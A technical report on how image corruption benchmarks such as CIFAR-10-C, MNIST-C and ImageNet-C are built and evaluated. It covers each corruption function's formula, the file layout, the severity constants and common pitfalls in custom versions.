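# Building corrupted image benchmarks: how CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C are made, and what goes wrong in custom versions

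## What a corruption benchmark measures

A corruption benchmark is a test set of deliberately degraded images, used to measure how well an image classifier handles poor input. Researchers make one by applying effects such as noise, blur and fog to every image in an ordinary test set and keeping the original labels. The classifier, which has normally learned from clean images only, then has to label the degraded ones. Most current work of this kind goes back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C and several smaller related benchmarks, including CIFAR-10-C.

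CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 1,000 test images per class, according to the dataset notes in *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization* (2024). The clean test set consists of the original, undegraded test images and their labels. For each of these images, CIFAR-10-C has 75 corrupted copies, one for each combination of 15 corruption types (kinds of degradation, such as Gaussian noise or fog) and five severity levels, from 1 (mildest) to 5. The copies keep the original label, so all 75 copies of a frog image are labelled "frog". The code that turns a clean image and a severity level into a degraded image is called a corruption function.

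That last step depends on label preservation, the assumption that a person would still call the corrupted image a frog. Hendrycks and Dietterich illustrate their levels with a frog under impulse noise (scattered pixels knocked to extreme values) and describe the range as "from negligible to pulverizing". If the noise is so heavy that nobody could recognize the frog, we learn little about the classifier from a wrong answer, but the benchmark still counts it as an error.

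### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expected accuracy. Let $f$ be the classifier, $(x, y)$ an image and its label drawn from the ordinary data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $c$ a corruption function drawn from a set $C$. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big].$$

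A corruption benchmark measures a classifier's accuracy under each fixed corruption, such as fog at severity level 3, then averages those accuracies over the corruptions in the set.

In the definition, the probability of drawing each corruption approximates how often it occurs in the real world. The benchmark doesn't have these frequencies, so it gives the five levels equal weight within each type and then averages over the 15 types (after dividing by a baseline model's errors, if the score is the mean corruption error, or mCE). There is no particular reason to think that frost and JPEG artefacts are equally common in images from a phone or car camera, so the score estimates real-world performance only to the extent that this designed mix of corruptions resembles real conditions.

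The corruptions also vary widely in difficulty. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use as their baseline, misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet images. Averaged over the five severity levels, its error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise.

Adversarial robustness, the more heavily studied property, is about the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as

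$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x + \delta) = y\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the pixels and $b$ is a small budget that limits its size. (As printed, one $\delta$ has to serve for all images. Attacks usually compute a separate one for each image.) The attacker looks for the tiny change that does the most harm to this particular classifier. Corruption functions take no account of the classifier, and their effects can be large and plainly visible. Every model therefore faces the same images, which makes the test much easier to repeat than an adversarial evaluation, where a stronger attack can always turn up later and overturn the result.

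Robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to corruption do not always go together. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tests six models on a corrupted version of MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network averaged 91.21% accuracy. Three networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks averaged between 78.86% and 81.14%, and one of them fell to 10.36% under increased brightness, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Earlier work cited by Mu and Gilmer found that another of the three resists attacks by thresholding pixels near the middle of their range. This works while digits are nearly pure black and white, but presumably fails once brightness or fog pushes the background across the threshold. Adversarial training does not hurt corruption robustness in every case, however. Mu and Gilmer note that it had improved results on CIFAR-10-C.

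In the same results, the ordinary network's 91.21% average obscures much lower scores on some corruptions, including 56.33% on digits shifted within the frame and 67.17% on digits reduced to their edges. The average also includes the clean digits as a sixteenth row. Without them, the mean over the 15 corruptions is 90.68% (this report's calculation from the published table).

### The family of datasets

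| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Main types × levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 15 × 5 |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 200 | 64 × 64 | 15 × 5 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 32 × 32 | 15 × 5 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 32 × 32 | 15 × 5 |
| MNIST-C | 10 | 28 × 28 | 15 × 1 |

The first four come from Hendrycks and Dietterich and share their list of types, which falls into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise.
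- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression.

The grouping is a convenience, and other researchers don't always keep to it. For instance, *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) lists brightness under digital. This matters only to someone comparing group averages, but their comparison would be wrong without any warning.

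Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 corruption types in MNIST-C to suit small black-and-white digits and, unlike in the other benchmarks, gave each type a single severity. Only six of them (shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, motion blur, brightness and fog) are also among the 15 main types of ImageNet-C. The other nine include shears, rotations, zigzag lines and a stripe of inverted pixels.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four extra corruption types for validation, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Researchers can tune a training method on these related corruptions and keep the 15 main types unseen until the final evaluation. Tuning on the main types would fit the method to the test and overstate its robustness.

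People use the extra types in several ways. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* describes training on 12 of the 15 main types at level 5 and holding back Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation as the unseen test. This openly reverses the intended roles. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) distinguishes the 15 test types from the 4 validation types but then plots an average over all 19. The way the data is distributed probably encourages this. The CIFAR loader in the Python library PyTorch-OOD (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.cifar*) puts the extra and main types in one alphabetical list, so a loop over the list includes them all.

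### How the CIFAR-10-C files are arranged

CIFAR-10-C comes as one NumPy array per corruption type, plus a label file. Each array holds 50,000 images, which is the 10,000-image test set five times over. The download page, Hendrycks and Dietterich's *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), gives the order: the first 10,000 images are the test set at severity 1 and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5. Levels 2 to 4 fill the space between. Counting from zero, the copy of test image $i$ at level $s$ is therefore at position

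$$10{,}000\,(s - 1) + i.$$

A frog at position 4 in the clean test set appears at positions 4, 10,004, 20,004, 30,004 and 40,004 of the fog array, and at the same five positions in every other array, so a single file, labels.npy, works for all of them. This layout is easy to misuse because a script that reads only the first 10,000 images of each array runs without errors and reports accuracy at the mildest level as accuracy on the whole benchmark.

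*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023), a survey, reports 950,000 images each for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which is 19 arrays of 50,000. The archive's listed size of 2.9 GB agrees with that count, since 950,000 images take up 2.92 GB at one byte for each of three colour values per pixel (this report's calculation). A total of 750,000 is also correct for the same release if only the 15 main corruption types are counted.

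ImageNet-C consists of JPEG files, so, as Hendrycks and Dietterich point out, an ImageNet-C image with Gaussian noise has also undergone some light JPEG compression. In the README of their code repository, they strongly prefer evaluation on the released files (the corrupted images published with the benchmark) to computing the corruptions in memory, so that results are deterministic and consistent. Several corruption functions contain randomness. For example, each image gets its own fog cloud, so running the code again may produce a different test set.

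Released files can also have faults. *Tiny ImageNet-C (Fixed)*, uploaded in 2023, replaces defective frost images in the earlier Tiny ImageNet-C files. Two papers that report results on "Tiny ImageNet-C" may therefore have used different frost images.

### Training on clean data

Under the benchmark's protocol, researchers train on the ordinary training set, plus any other data they like, and then test on the corrupted images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. *VITA* (2022), which proposes a data-augmentation method, follows this rule by keeping the 15 corruptions out of both the augmentation and the training.

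The rule exists because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. People are good at this, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of a new Instagram filter, which doesn't stop anyone from recognising what is in the photograph. A network can learn one corruption very well and improve little on others, and Mu and Gilmer measured how large the difference is. They had 31 candidate corruptions for MNIST-C, and they fine-tuned a network trained on clean digits in different ways. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in per cent.

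| Test corruption | Clean digits only | Fine-tuned on the 30 other corruptions | Fine-tuned on this corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 56.33 | 87.39 | 99.07 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 73.98 | 99.11 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 85.40 | 99.39 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 75.36 | 99.28 |

Fine-tuning on the corruption used in the test always brings accuracy back to roughly the clean level. Fine-tuning on the other 30 corruptions instead helps a lot with shifted digits and a little with edge images, but makes the network clearly worse on scaled and striped digits. Averaged over all 31 corruptions, accuracy on the held-out one rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. A score from a model trained on the test corruptions therefore measures something different from a clean-trained model's score, and listing the two in the same column is misleading even if both are correct.

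Training on "clean" data can still involve altered images, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring. Uniform noise is fairly similar to the Gaussian noise in the test, and they acknowledge that random cropping overlaps with translation. That overlap doesn't matter for ImageNet-C, which doesn't include translation. But MNIST-C does include it, and the ordinary network did worst on that corruption. A digit classifier trained with routine random crops would probably score much better on MNIST-C for that reason alone. Saying that a model "was trained on clean data" is therefore of limited use unless the augmentation is also listed.

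### Why researchers make their own versions

SVHN and EMNIST also come up often in this area. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google Street View photographs and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, often with parts of neighbouring digits visible at the sides, according to MLDatasets' *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*. EMNIST, which Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *EMNIST*, extends MNIST to handwritten letters in the same 28-by-28 greyscale format.

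Neither SVHN nor EMNIST has an official corrupted version. The README lists ImageNet-C, Tiny ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and Mu and Gilmer covered only MNIST. As of October 2026, nobody else appears to have published a widely used corrupted SVHN or EMNIST. The nearest thing to a public corrupted SVHN is in *corrupt_ood_cifar10*, a Hugging Face upload by dingw (2024), but it is meant to supply images from outside CIFAR-10 for testing CIFAR-10 models, not to benchmark digit recognition.

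Researchers who want a corrupted version of a dataset that has no released one generate it themselves, and the result is a custom variant. SVHN images have the same shape as CIFAR-10 images, and EMNIST images have the same shape as MNIST images, so the published corruption functions run on them without an error. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) produced an SVHN-C this way for a study of software-testing methods. It also generated its own CIFAR-10-C, even though released files exist. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) tests on EMNIST letters with rotation, Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and cut-out patches, each at a strength chosen for that paper. Its convolutional network's accuracy falls from 93.21% on clean letters to 3.84% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Guessing among 26 letters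 would give 3.85% (this report's calculation). Without a shared reference version, an outsider can't easily tell whether the drop comes from the network or from how the noisy images were prepared.

Some custom variants become public resources. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) found no suitable corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST, so it adapted the MNIST-C functions and added flips and rotations because nearly all the garments face the same way. The resulting dataset is public as *Fashion-Mnist-C (Corrupted Fashion-Mnist)*, and Li and colleagues took their corrupted clothing images from a public repository instead of making new ones. xAILab Bamberg's *MedMNIST-C* covers 12 medical datasets with corruptions specific to each imaging method, and *uTHCD-C* (2026) similarly has ten corruption types for Tamil handwriting, including stroke thinning.

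Benchmarks with the same name can also contain different data. Mu and Gilmer released a dataset called MNIST-C in 2019. Zhang (2026), in *RECAP*, applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at five severity levels to the MNIST test set and gave the resulting 75 test sets the same name.

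## How each corruption is computed

The descriptions below are based on two versions of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (aliborji, 2020) contains a nearly unaltered copy of the script for the 64-pixel edition of ImageNet-C. YAMLE, a Python machine-learning library, includes an adapted version that also lists the severity constants (the numbers, such as a noise standard deviation, that define each severity level) for 32-pixel images, the size used in CIFAR-10. The constants depend on image size, though the algorithms barely do. All worked examples below use the 32-pixel constants.

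### The steps most functions share

An ordinary colour image stores three integers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Most corruption functions process these values in the same order:

1. Divide them by 255, so that black is 0 and full brightness is 1.
2. Change them according to the corruption's own formula.
3. Clip the results, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
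4. Multiply by 255.

The script that called the function then converts the results to 8-bit integers, which drops everything after the decimal point.

At the strongest level, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. A pixel's red value of 200 becomes 0.7843 when divided by 255. If the random draw is one standard deviation above zero, the value rises to 0.8843. Clipping doesn't change it, and multiplying by 255 gives 225.5, which is stored in the image file as 225. A draw of three standard deviations would give 1.0843, which is clipped to 1 and stored as 255.

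Dropping the fraction darkens a noisy image by about half a grey level on average, which is too little to see. But if someone tries to reproduce the released files with code that rounds to the nearest integer, roughly half the pixels would be off by one level, even with identical random draws (this report's calculation).

Clipping has a larger effect at the ends of the range. On a black pixel, half of the Gaussian draws are negative and are clipped to 0, while the positive half are kept. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the noise therefore makes black pixels about 10 levels brighter on average and white pixels about 10 levels darker (this report's calculation). This affects images of handwritten digits on a black background more than photographs, because almost all pixels in the digit images are at one of the two extremes and few pixels in photographs are.

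Eleven of the 15 main types use this pipeline. The other four (motion blur, frost, pixelation and JPEG compression) work directly on the 0–255 values, but their results go through the same final conversion. The image-augmentation library imgaug, which wraps a packaged version of the functions, also converts to 8-bit integers as its last step.

The steps before and after the corruption function also affect the result. The 64-pixel script shrinks each ImageNet photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, corrupts it, and saves it as a JPEG at quality 85. CIFAR-10-C avoids this extra compression because it stores pixel values directly in arrays. Shrinking has to come before the corruption because it averages neighbouring pixels, which would remove much of the noise. The version history of a regenerated ImageNet-C in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists a fix to the order of cropping and resizing, so the first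 version apparently had them in the wrong order.

### Noise

In the formulas below, $x$ is one colour value of the clean image on the 0–1 scale, $x'$ is the corrupted value before clipping, and $c$ is the severity constant.

Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light. It adds a random amount to each value:

$$x' = x + c\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The function draws a separate random value for every pixel and colour channel, so a 32×32 colour image needs 3,072 draws. The red, green and blue values change independently, so the noise looks like coloured grain even on a grey object.

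Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in separate photons, and a camera that collects few photons gets an unreliable count. The function treats $c$ as the expected number of photons from a completely white pixel, draws a count from a Poisson distribution, and divides by $c$ again:

$$x' = \frac{P}{c}, \qquad P \sim \text{Poisson}(c\,x).$$

A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so $x'$ has mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x/c}$. A smaller $c$ therefore means stronger noise, and bright pixels are noisier than dark ones in absolute terms. At the strongest level, where $c$ is 50, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 for a pixel value of 200 and about 10 for a value of 20. Relative to brightness, the dark pixel is noisier, at about 50% against 16% (this report's calculation). A black pixel never changes, because a Poisson variable with mean 0 is always 0.

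Impulse noise replaces some values outright, as bit errors can:

$$x' = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } c/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } c/2 \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich call impulse noise a colour analogue of salt-and-pepper noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns whole pixels black or white, but this function treats the three colour channels separately, so most affected pixels take on a strong tint such as red, cyan or yellow. Seldon's *Source code for alibi_detect.utils.perturbation*, another adaptation of the functions, documents $c$ as the proportion of pixels to replace. For colour images, $c is actually the proportion of colour values, so the share of pixels affected is larger. At $c = 0.07$, about 19.6% of pixels have at least one of their three values replaced (this report's calculation).

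### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The kernel is the table of weights. If $k(q)$ is the weight for a neighbour at offset $q$, the blurred value at position $p$ is

$$x'(p) = \sum_q k(q)\, x(p + q).$$

**Defocus blur** imitates an out-of-focus lens, which spreads each point of light into a small disk. The kernel is therefore a disk with equal weights inside and zero outside. The function sets every grid point within the chosen radius to 1, divides the grid by the number of those points, and then smooths the disk slightly with a Gaussian to soften its jagged edge. It applies the kernel to each channel separately.

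On 32-pixel images, the disk's radius at levels 1 to 3 is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 pixels, so the disk contains only its central pixel. All the blurring at those levels comes from the smoothing, which was only meant to soften the disk's edge. At level 1, each pixel keeps about 84% of its own value. The disk becomes a five-pixel cross at level 4 (radius 1) and a 3 × 3 square at level 5 (radius 1.5). We calculated these shapes from the constants in YAMLE.

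**Glass blur.** This type imitates frosted glass and has three stages:

1. Blur the image lightly with a Gaussian kernel and convert the result to 8-bit integers.
2. Go through the image from the bottom-right corner, choose a random nearby position for each pixel, and move pixel values between the two positions. Some levels repeat this pass.
3. Blur again with the same Gaussian kernel.

A comment in the code describes the second stage as a swap, and Mu and Gilmer likewise describe glass blur as locally shuffling pixels. On a colour image, however, the line that should swap two pixels only copies one over the other. The code uses the NumPy array library, in which an expression for one colour pixel refers to the stored values instead of copying them. The first half of the swap therefore overwrites the value that the second half needs. On a two-dimensional greyscale array, the same line does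 swap the pixels (this report's reading of the code).

The random offsets are also lopsided, because the code draws them from $-\delta$ up to but not including $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the largest allowed move. All the 32-pixel levels set $\delta$ to 1, so the only possible offsets are −1 and 0. Each pixel either keeps its value or takes the one above it, to its left, or diagonally above and to the left. Glass blur therefore shifts the picture down and to the right by an average of half a pixel per pass, or a whole pixel at levels 4 and 5, which make two passes (this report's calculation).

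**Motion blur.** The original code passes the image to ImageMagick, a separate image-processing program, along with a radius $r$, a width $\sigma$ and a random angle $\theta$ between −45 and 45 degrees. ImageMagick averages each pixel with others along a line in that direction, on one side only, like a trail:

$$x'(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{2r} w_k\, x(p + k\,u_\theta), \qquad w_k \propto e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2},$$

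where $u_\theta$ is a step of one pixel at angle $\theta$. The angle range keeps the trail closer to horizontal than to vertical. The width matters more than the radius. At level 1 the radius is 6 but $\sigma$ is only 1, so the pixel itself gets 57% of the weight, its neighbour 35%, and the next one 8%, with almost nothing left for the other ten (this report's calculation). YAMLE doesn't use ImageMagick and substitutes a kernel of its own, which is a different blur.

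**Zoom blur.** If a camera rushes towards an object during the exposure, the sensor records the object at several sizes at once. The function enlarges the image by a series of factors starting at 1, crops each copy back to the original size, and averages all of them with the clean image:

$$x' = \frac{x + \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j(x)}{n + 1},$$

where $z_j$ enlarges by the $j$-th factor. The factors go up in steps of 0.01 on small images. A factor of 1 does nothing, so the clean image counts at least twice. On a 32-pixel image it counts three times, because enlarging 32 pixels by 1.01 gives 32.32, which rounds back to 32. The crop can't always be central either. For a factor of 1.04 the code keeps 31 of the 32 pixels, and since it can't leave half a pixel on each side, it starts from the top-left corner (this report's calculation). At 224 pixels these rounding effects would be much harder to notice.

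### Weather

**Fog.** The function makes a random, cloud-like pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating artificial landscapes. The algorithm starts with a square grid in which only the corners have values. It sets the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random amount, then sets the middle of each edge similarly from the points around it. It repeats the process on the four smaller squares this creates, using smaller random amounts each round. A 32-pixel map takes five rounds. The code then rescales the map so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1.

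A constant called wibbledecay controls the texture. Each round, the code divides a variable by this constant, and the size of the random amounts is proportional to the square of that variable. A decay of 3 divides the random amounts by nine each round and gives smooth banks of fog. The strongest level uses a decay of 1.75, which divides them by only about three and leaves more fine detail.

If $F$ is the finished map, $m$ the largest value anywhere in the clean image, and $c$ the thickness of the fog, then

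$$x' = (x + c\,F)\,\frac{m}{m + c}.$$

The fraction at the end rescales the result so that it never exceeds the clean image's maximum. It also reduces contrast everywhere, including where there is no fog. With $m = 1$ and $c = 1.5$, a white pixel at the clearest point of the map drops to 0.4, which is darker than a black pixel at the foggiest point, which rises to 0.6 (this report's calculation). All three channels receive the same map, so the fog is grey.

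**Frost.** Frost is the only type that uses real photographs. The function picks a photograph of ice crystals, shrinks it to 20% of its size for 32-pixel images (30% for 64-pixel ones), cuts out a random piece as large as the image, and blends the two:

$$x' = a\,x + b\,f,$$

where $f$ is the frost value and $a$ and $b$ are constants. This happens on the 0–255 scale. The weights add up to more than 1, so frost brightens the image overall. At the strongest level they are 0.75 and 0.45, and a pixel of 200 under a frost value of 240 gives 258, which clips to 255. The code lists six photographs but draws its random index from 0 to 4, so it never uses the sixth.

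**Snow.** This function has seven constants per level, more than any other, and works in six steps:

1. Draw a layer of Gaussian noise with one value per pixel.
2. Enlarge it by a factor of 1 or more, so that single bright specks become bigger flakes.
3. Set everything below a threshold to 0. What remains is the flakes.
4. Streak the flakes with ImageMagick's motion blur at a random angle between −135 and −45 degrees, so that they fall roughly downwards.
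5. Whiten the image.
6. Add the flake layer to it, then add the same layer again, turned by 180 degrees.

With $g$ for the greyscale version of the image, $s$ for the streaked flakes, $R(s)$ for the turned copy and $b$ for a constant below 1, the last two steps are

$$x' = b\,x + (1 - b)\max(x,\; 1.5\,g + 0.5) + s + R(s).$$

At level 1, the noise has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. The threshold is 0.6, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 0.6% of the values exceed the threshold, or six flakes in a 32×32 image, so the corrupted image has about a dozen streaks. The whitening affects every pixel, whether or not a flake lands on it. At level 5, where $b$ is 0.8, a black pixel rises to 0.1, or about 25 on the 0–255 scale (this report's calculation).

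**Brightness.** The function converts the image to HSV, a colour format that separates hue, saturation and value, where value $V$ is simply the largest of the red, green and blue components. It adds the constant $c$ to $V$, clips at 1, and converts back. Since hue and saturation stay the same, the effect on each colour component is a multiplication:

$$x' = x\,\frac{\min(V + c,\, 1)}{V}.$$

With $c = 0.3$, a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 would have its red component pass the maximum, so $V$ becomes 1 and the pixel becomes 255, 127 and 63. Darker pixels change proportionally more. A black pixel has no colour to scale, so it becomes a grey of 76 (this report's calculation).

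### Digital corruptions

**Contrast.** The function calculates the mean $\mu$ of each colour channel over the whole image and moves every value towards it:

$$x' = \mu + c\,(x - \mu).$$

With $\mu$ at 120 and $c = 0.15$, a value of 200 becomes 132. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that real-world contrast can be high or low, but all their constants are below 1, so the function only lowers contrast. Seldon's documentation wrongly states that a lower strength gives more contrast. The code below that note multiplies by the strength, so a lower strength gives less contrast.

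**Elastic transformation.** This function moves pixels around without changing their colours, apart from some smoothing when it interpolates between them. It distorts the image in two stages. The code first chooses three fixed points near the middle of the image, shifts each by a random amount of up to $a$ pixels in both directions, and stretches the whole image to match. This is an affine transformation, so straight lines stay straight. The code then draws a random horizontal and vertical displacement for every pixel, smooths both fields with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ so that neighbouring pixels move together, multiplies them by $\alpha$, and reads each pixel's new value from the displaced position:

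$$x'(p) = x_A\big(p + \alpha\,(G_\sigma * u)(p)\big),$$

where $x_A$ is the image after the affine step, $u$ holds independent random numbers between −1 and 1, and $G_\sigma *$ stands for the smoothing.

At the mildest levels, nearly all the distortion comes from the first stage rather than the elastic second stage. At level 1, $\alpha$ is 0, so there is no elastic effect, while each of the three points can shift by up to 2.6 pixels. At level 2, the typical local displacement is about 0.04 pixels, which is too small to matter. By level 5, this displacement grows to about half a pixel, while the maximum shift of the three points shrinks to about one pixel (this report's calculation). A classifier's elastic transformation scores at low levels therefore mostly reflect how it handles slight stretching and skewing.

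**Pixelation.** The function shrinks the image and enlarges it again. At the strongest level the scale factor is 0.65, so a 32-by-32 image shrinks to 20 by 20 pixels (20.8 rounded down), each the average of the area it covers. Enlarging the image back to 32 by 32 repeats some of these pixels. Because 32 isn't a multiple of 20, 12 of the 20 columns appear twice and the other 8 once, so the blocks are uneven, unlike the regular squares people usually associate with pixelation.

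**JPEG compression.** The function saves the image in memory as a JPEG at the quality set by the severity constant, then reopens it. JPEG encoding separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. Lower quality means coarser rounding, especially for fine patterns, which causes blocky artefacts. A 32 by 32 pixel image has only 16 blocks for brightness, so one block can cover much of a frog's head.

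### The four extra types

Speckle noise is Gaussian noise scaled by pixel brightness, $x' = x(1 + c\,\varepsilon)$. Its standard deviation is $c\,x$, so it grows faster with brightness than shot noise, and like shot noise it leaves black pixels unchanged. Gaussian blur is a weighted average whose weights fall off with distance $|q|$ as $e^{-|q|^2/2c^2}$. Spatter makes blotches by smoothing random noise and keeping only the parts above a threshold. At levels 1 to 3 the blotches are water, and the function adds pale turquoise around their edges. At levels 4 and 5 they are mud, and brown replaces the image underneath.

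Saturation uses the HSV format again and changes the saturation $S$ to $a\,S + b$, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Levels 1 and 2 reduce the saturation, and levels 3 to 5 increase it. At levels 4 and 5, $b$ is above 0, so even a grey pixel gains some saturation. Grey has no hue, but the conversion code assigns it hue 0, which is red. A greyscale image therefore turns slightly pink at those levels (this report's reading of the code).

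### What is random and what is fixed

Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could, so that images at the same severity level would differ from one another as they would in reality. The table lists what each function randomizes for each image, what the severity level fixes, and what the code assumes about the image. "Colour axis" means the array needs a third dimension for colour, even if it holds only one channel.

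| Type | Random for each image | Fixed by the level | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Every added amount | Standard deviation | – |
| Shot noise | Every photon count | Photon scale | – |
| Impulse noise | Which values change, and whether to 0 or 1 | Expected share of values | – |
| Defocus blur | Nothing | Disk radius, smoothing | Three channels |
| Glass blur | Pixel moves | Blur width, largest move, passes | Colour axis, image size |
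| Motion blur | Angle | Radius, width | Image size, if the image is grey |
| Zoom blur | Nothing | Enlargement factors | Colour axis, square image |
| Snow | Flakes, angle of fall | Flake density and size, streak length, whitening | Three channels, image size |
| Frost | Photograph, position of the crop | Two blending weights | Three channels, image size |
| Fog | Cloud map | Thickness, texture | Colour axis, image size |
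| Brightness | Nothing | Shift of $V$ | Three channels |
| Contrast | Nothing | Shrinking factor | – |
| Elastic transformation | Shifts of three points, displacement fields | Maximum shift, strength, smoothing | Colour axis, image size |
| Pixelation | Nothing | Scale factor | Image size |
| JPEG compression | Nothing | Quality | – |

Six of the 15 corruption types involve no randomness, so anyone who regenerates CIFAR-10-C can check those six against the released files. They should match pixel for pixel, or very nearly if the image libraries have changed since. The other nine can match only statistically. TensorFlow's regenerated ImageNet-C keeps the random values fixed, so everyone who builds it gets the same images, but they differ from the ones Hendrycks and Dietterich released.

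Setting the seed, the number that determines the random draws, can also cause errors. imgaug lets the user pass a seed with each call. If a script passes the same seed for every image, all 10,000 images get the same pattern of noise, snow or fog.

The original ImageNet-C scripts may have a similar problem. The 64-pixel script uses PyTorch to process images in batches of 100 with six parallel workers, and older versions of PyTorch started all the workers with the same NumPy random state. With one of those versions, the first image in each of the first six batches would receive identical Gaussian noise, and the random sequence would restart at every severity level. Some images would also share the same fog pattern, though the effect on average accuracy over 50,000 images would be tiny. We inferred this from the code and have not checked the released images.

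### Greyscale images and other sizes

Six of the functions work on a greyscale image: the three kinds of noise, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other nine need a colour axis or produce a colour image. imgaug handles these by copying the grey values into three identical channels, running the function, and keeping only the first channel. This works, but it has some side effects. For example, the saturation function tints a grey image pink by lowering green and blue, but imgaug keeps only red, so the image comes out unchanged.

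Image size causes more trouble, because the 64-pixel script has the number 64 written into seven of its 15 main functions. aliborji adapted the script to 224-pixel images and had to edit fog, frost, snow and pixelation by hand, stretching a 64-pixel cloud map over the larger image. The glass-blur loop still says 64, so on a 224-pixel image it would scramble only the top-left corner. (The adapted script has glass blur switched off, so this did no harm there.)

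Motion blur depends on image size in a less obvious way. ImageMagick may return a grey picture as a two-dimensional array, and the code detects this by checking whether the array is exactly 64 by 64. If it is, the code copies it into three channels. Otherwise, the code treats the array as a colour image and reverses the order of the colour channels. With a 28 by 28 grey image, for example, this keeps three columns of pixels and discards the rest (this report's reading of the code).

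Packaged versions document their limits on image size, though not always correctly. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* specifies a 224 × 224 × 3 array. imgaug does not accept images smaller than 32 pixels, so users must enlarge or pad MNIST and EMNIST images first. YAMLE takes the size as a parameter, and its documentation specifies a square image whose size is a multiple of 2. A 28-pixel digit meets that condition but still fails in two of the functions, because fog needs a power-of-two size for its cloud map and elastic transformation has no constants for images below 32 pixels.

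## What the five severity levels mean

In the corruption code, a severity level is only a position in a list. The Gaussian noise function for 32-pixel images has the list 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, so level 3 sets the standard deviation of the noise to 0.08. No formula relates these five values to one another or to the five settings for fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted several levels because real corruptions vary in intensity, and they seem to have chosen the values by hand.

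Most functions also have different lists for different image sizes. The table shows YAMLE's lists for seven of the 15 main types. The third set applies to all images larger than 64 pixels, in practice ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels. YAMLE's code is adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's scripts, so anyone regenerating a benchmark should first compare these values with the originals.

| Type and constant | Image size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
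|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 32 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 64 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| | ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise: photon scale (lower is stronger) | 32 | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| | 64 | 250 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| | ImageNet | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Defocus blur: disk radius in pixels | 32 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
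| | 64 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| | ImageNet | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus blur: width of the smoothing in pixels | 32 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| | 64 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| | ImageNet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contrast: share of contrast kept (lower is stronger) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| | 64 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
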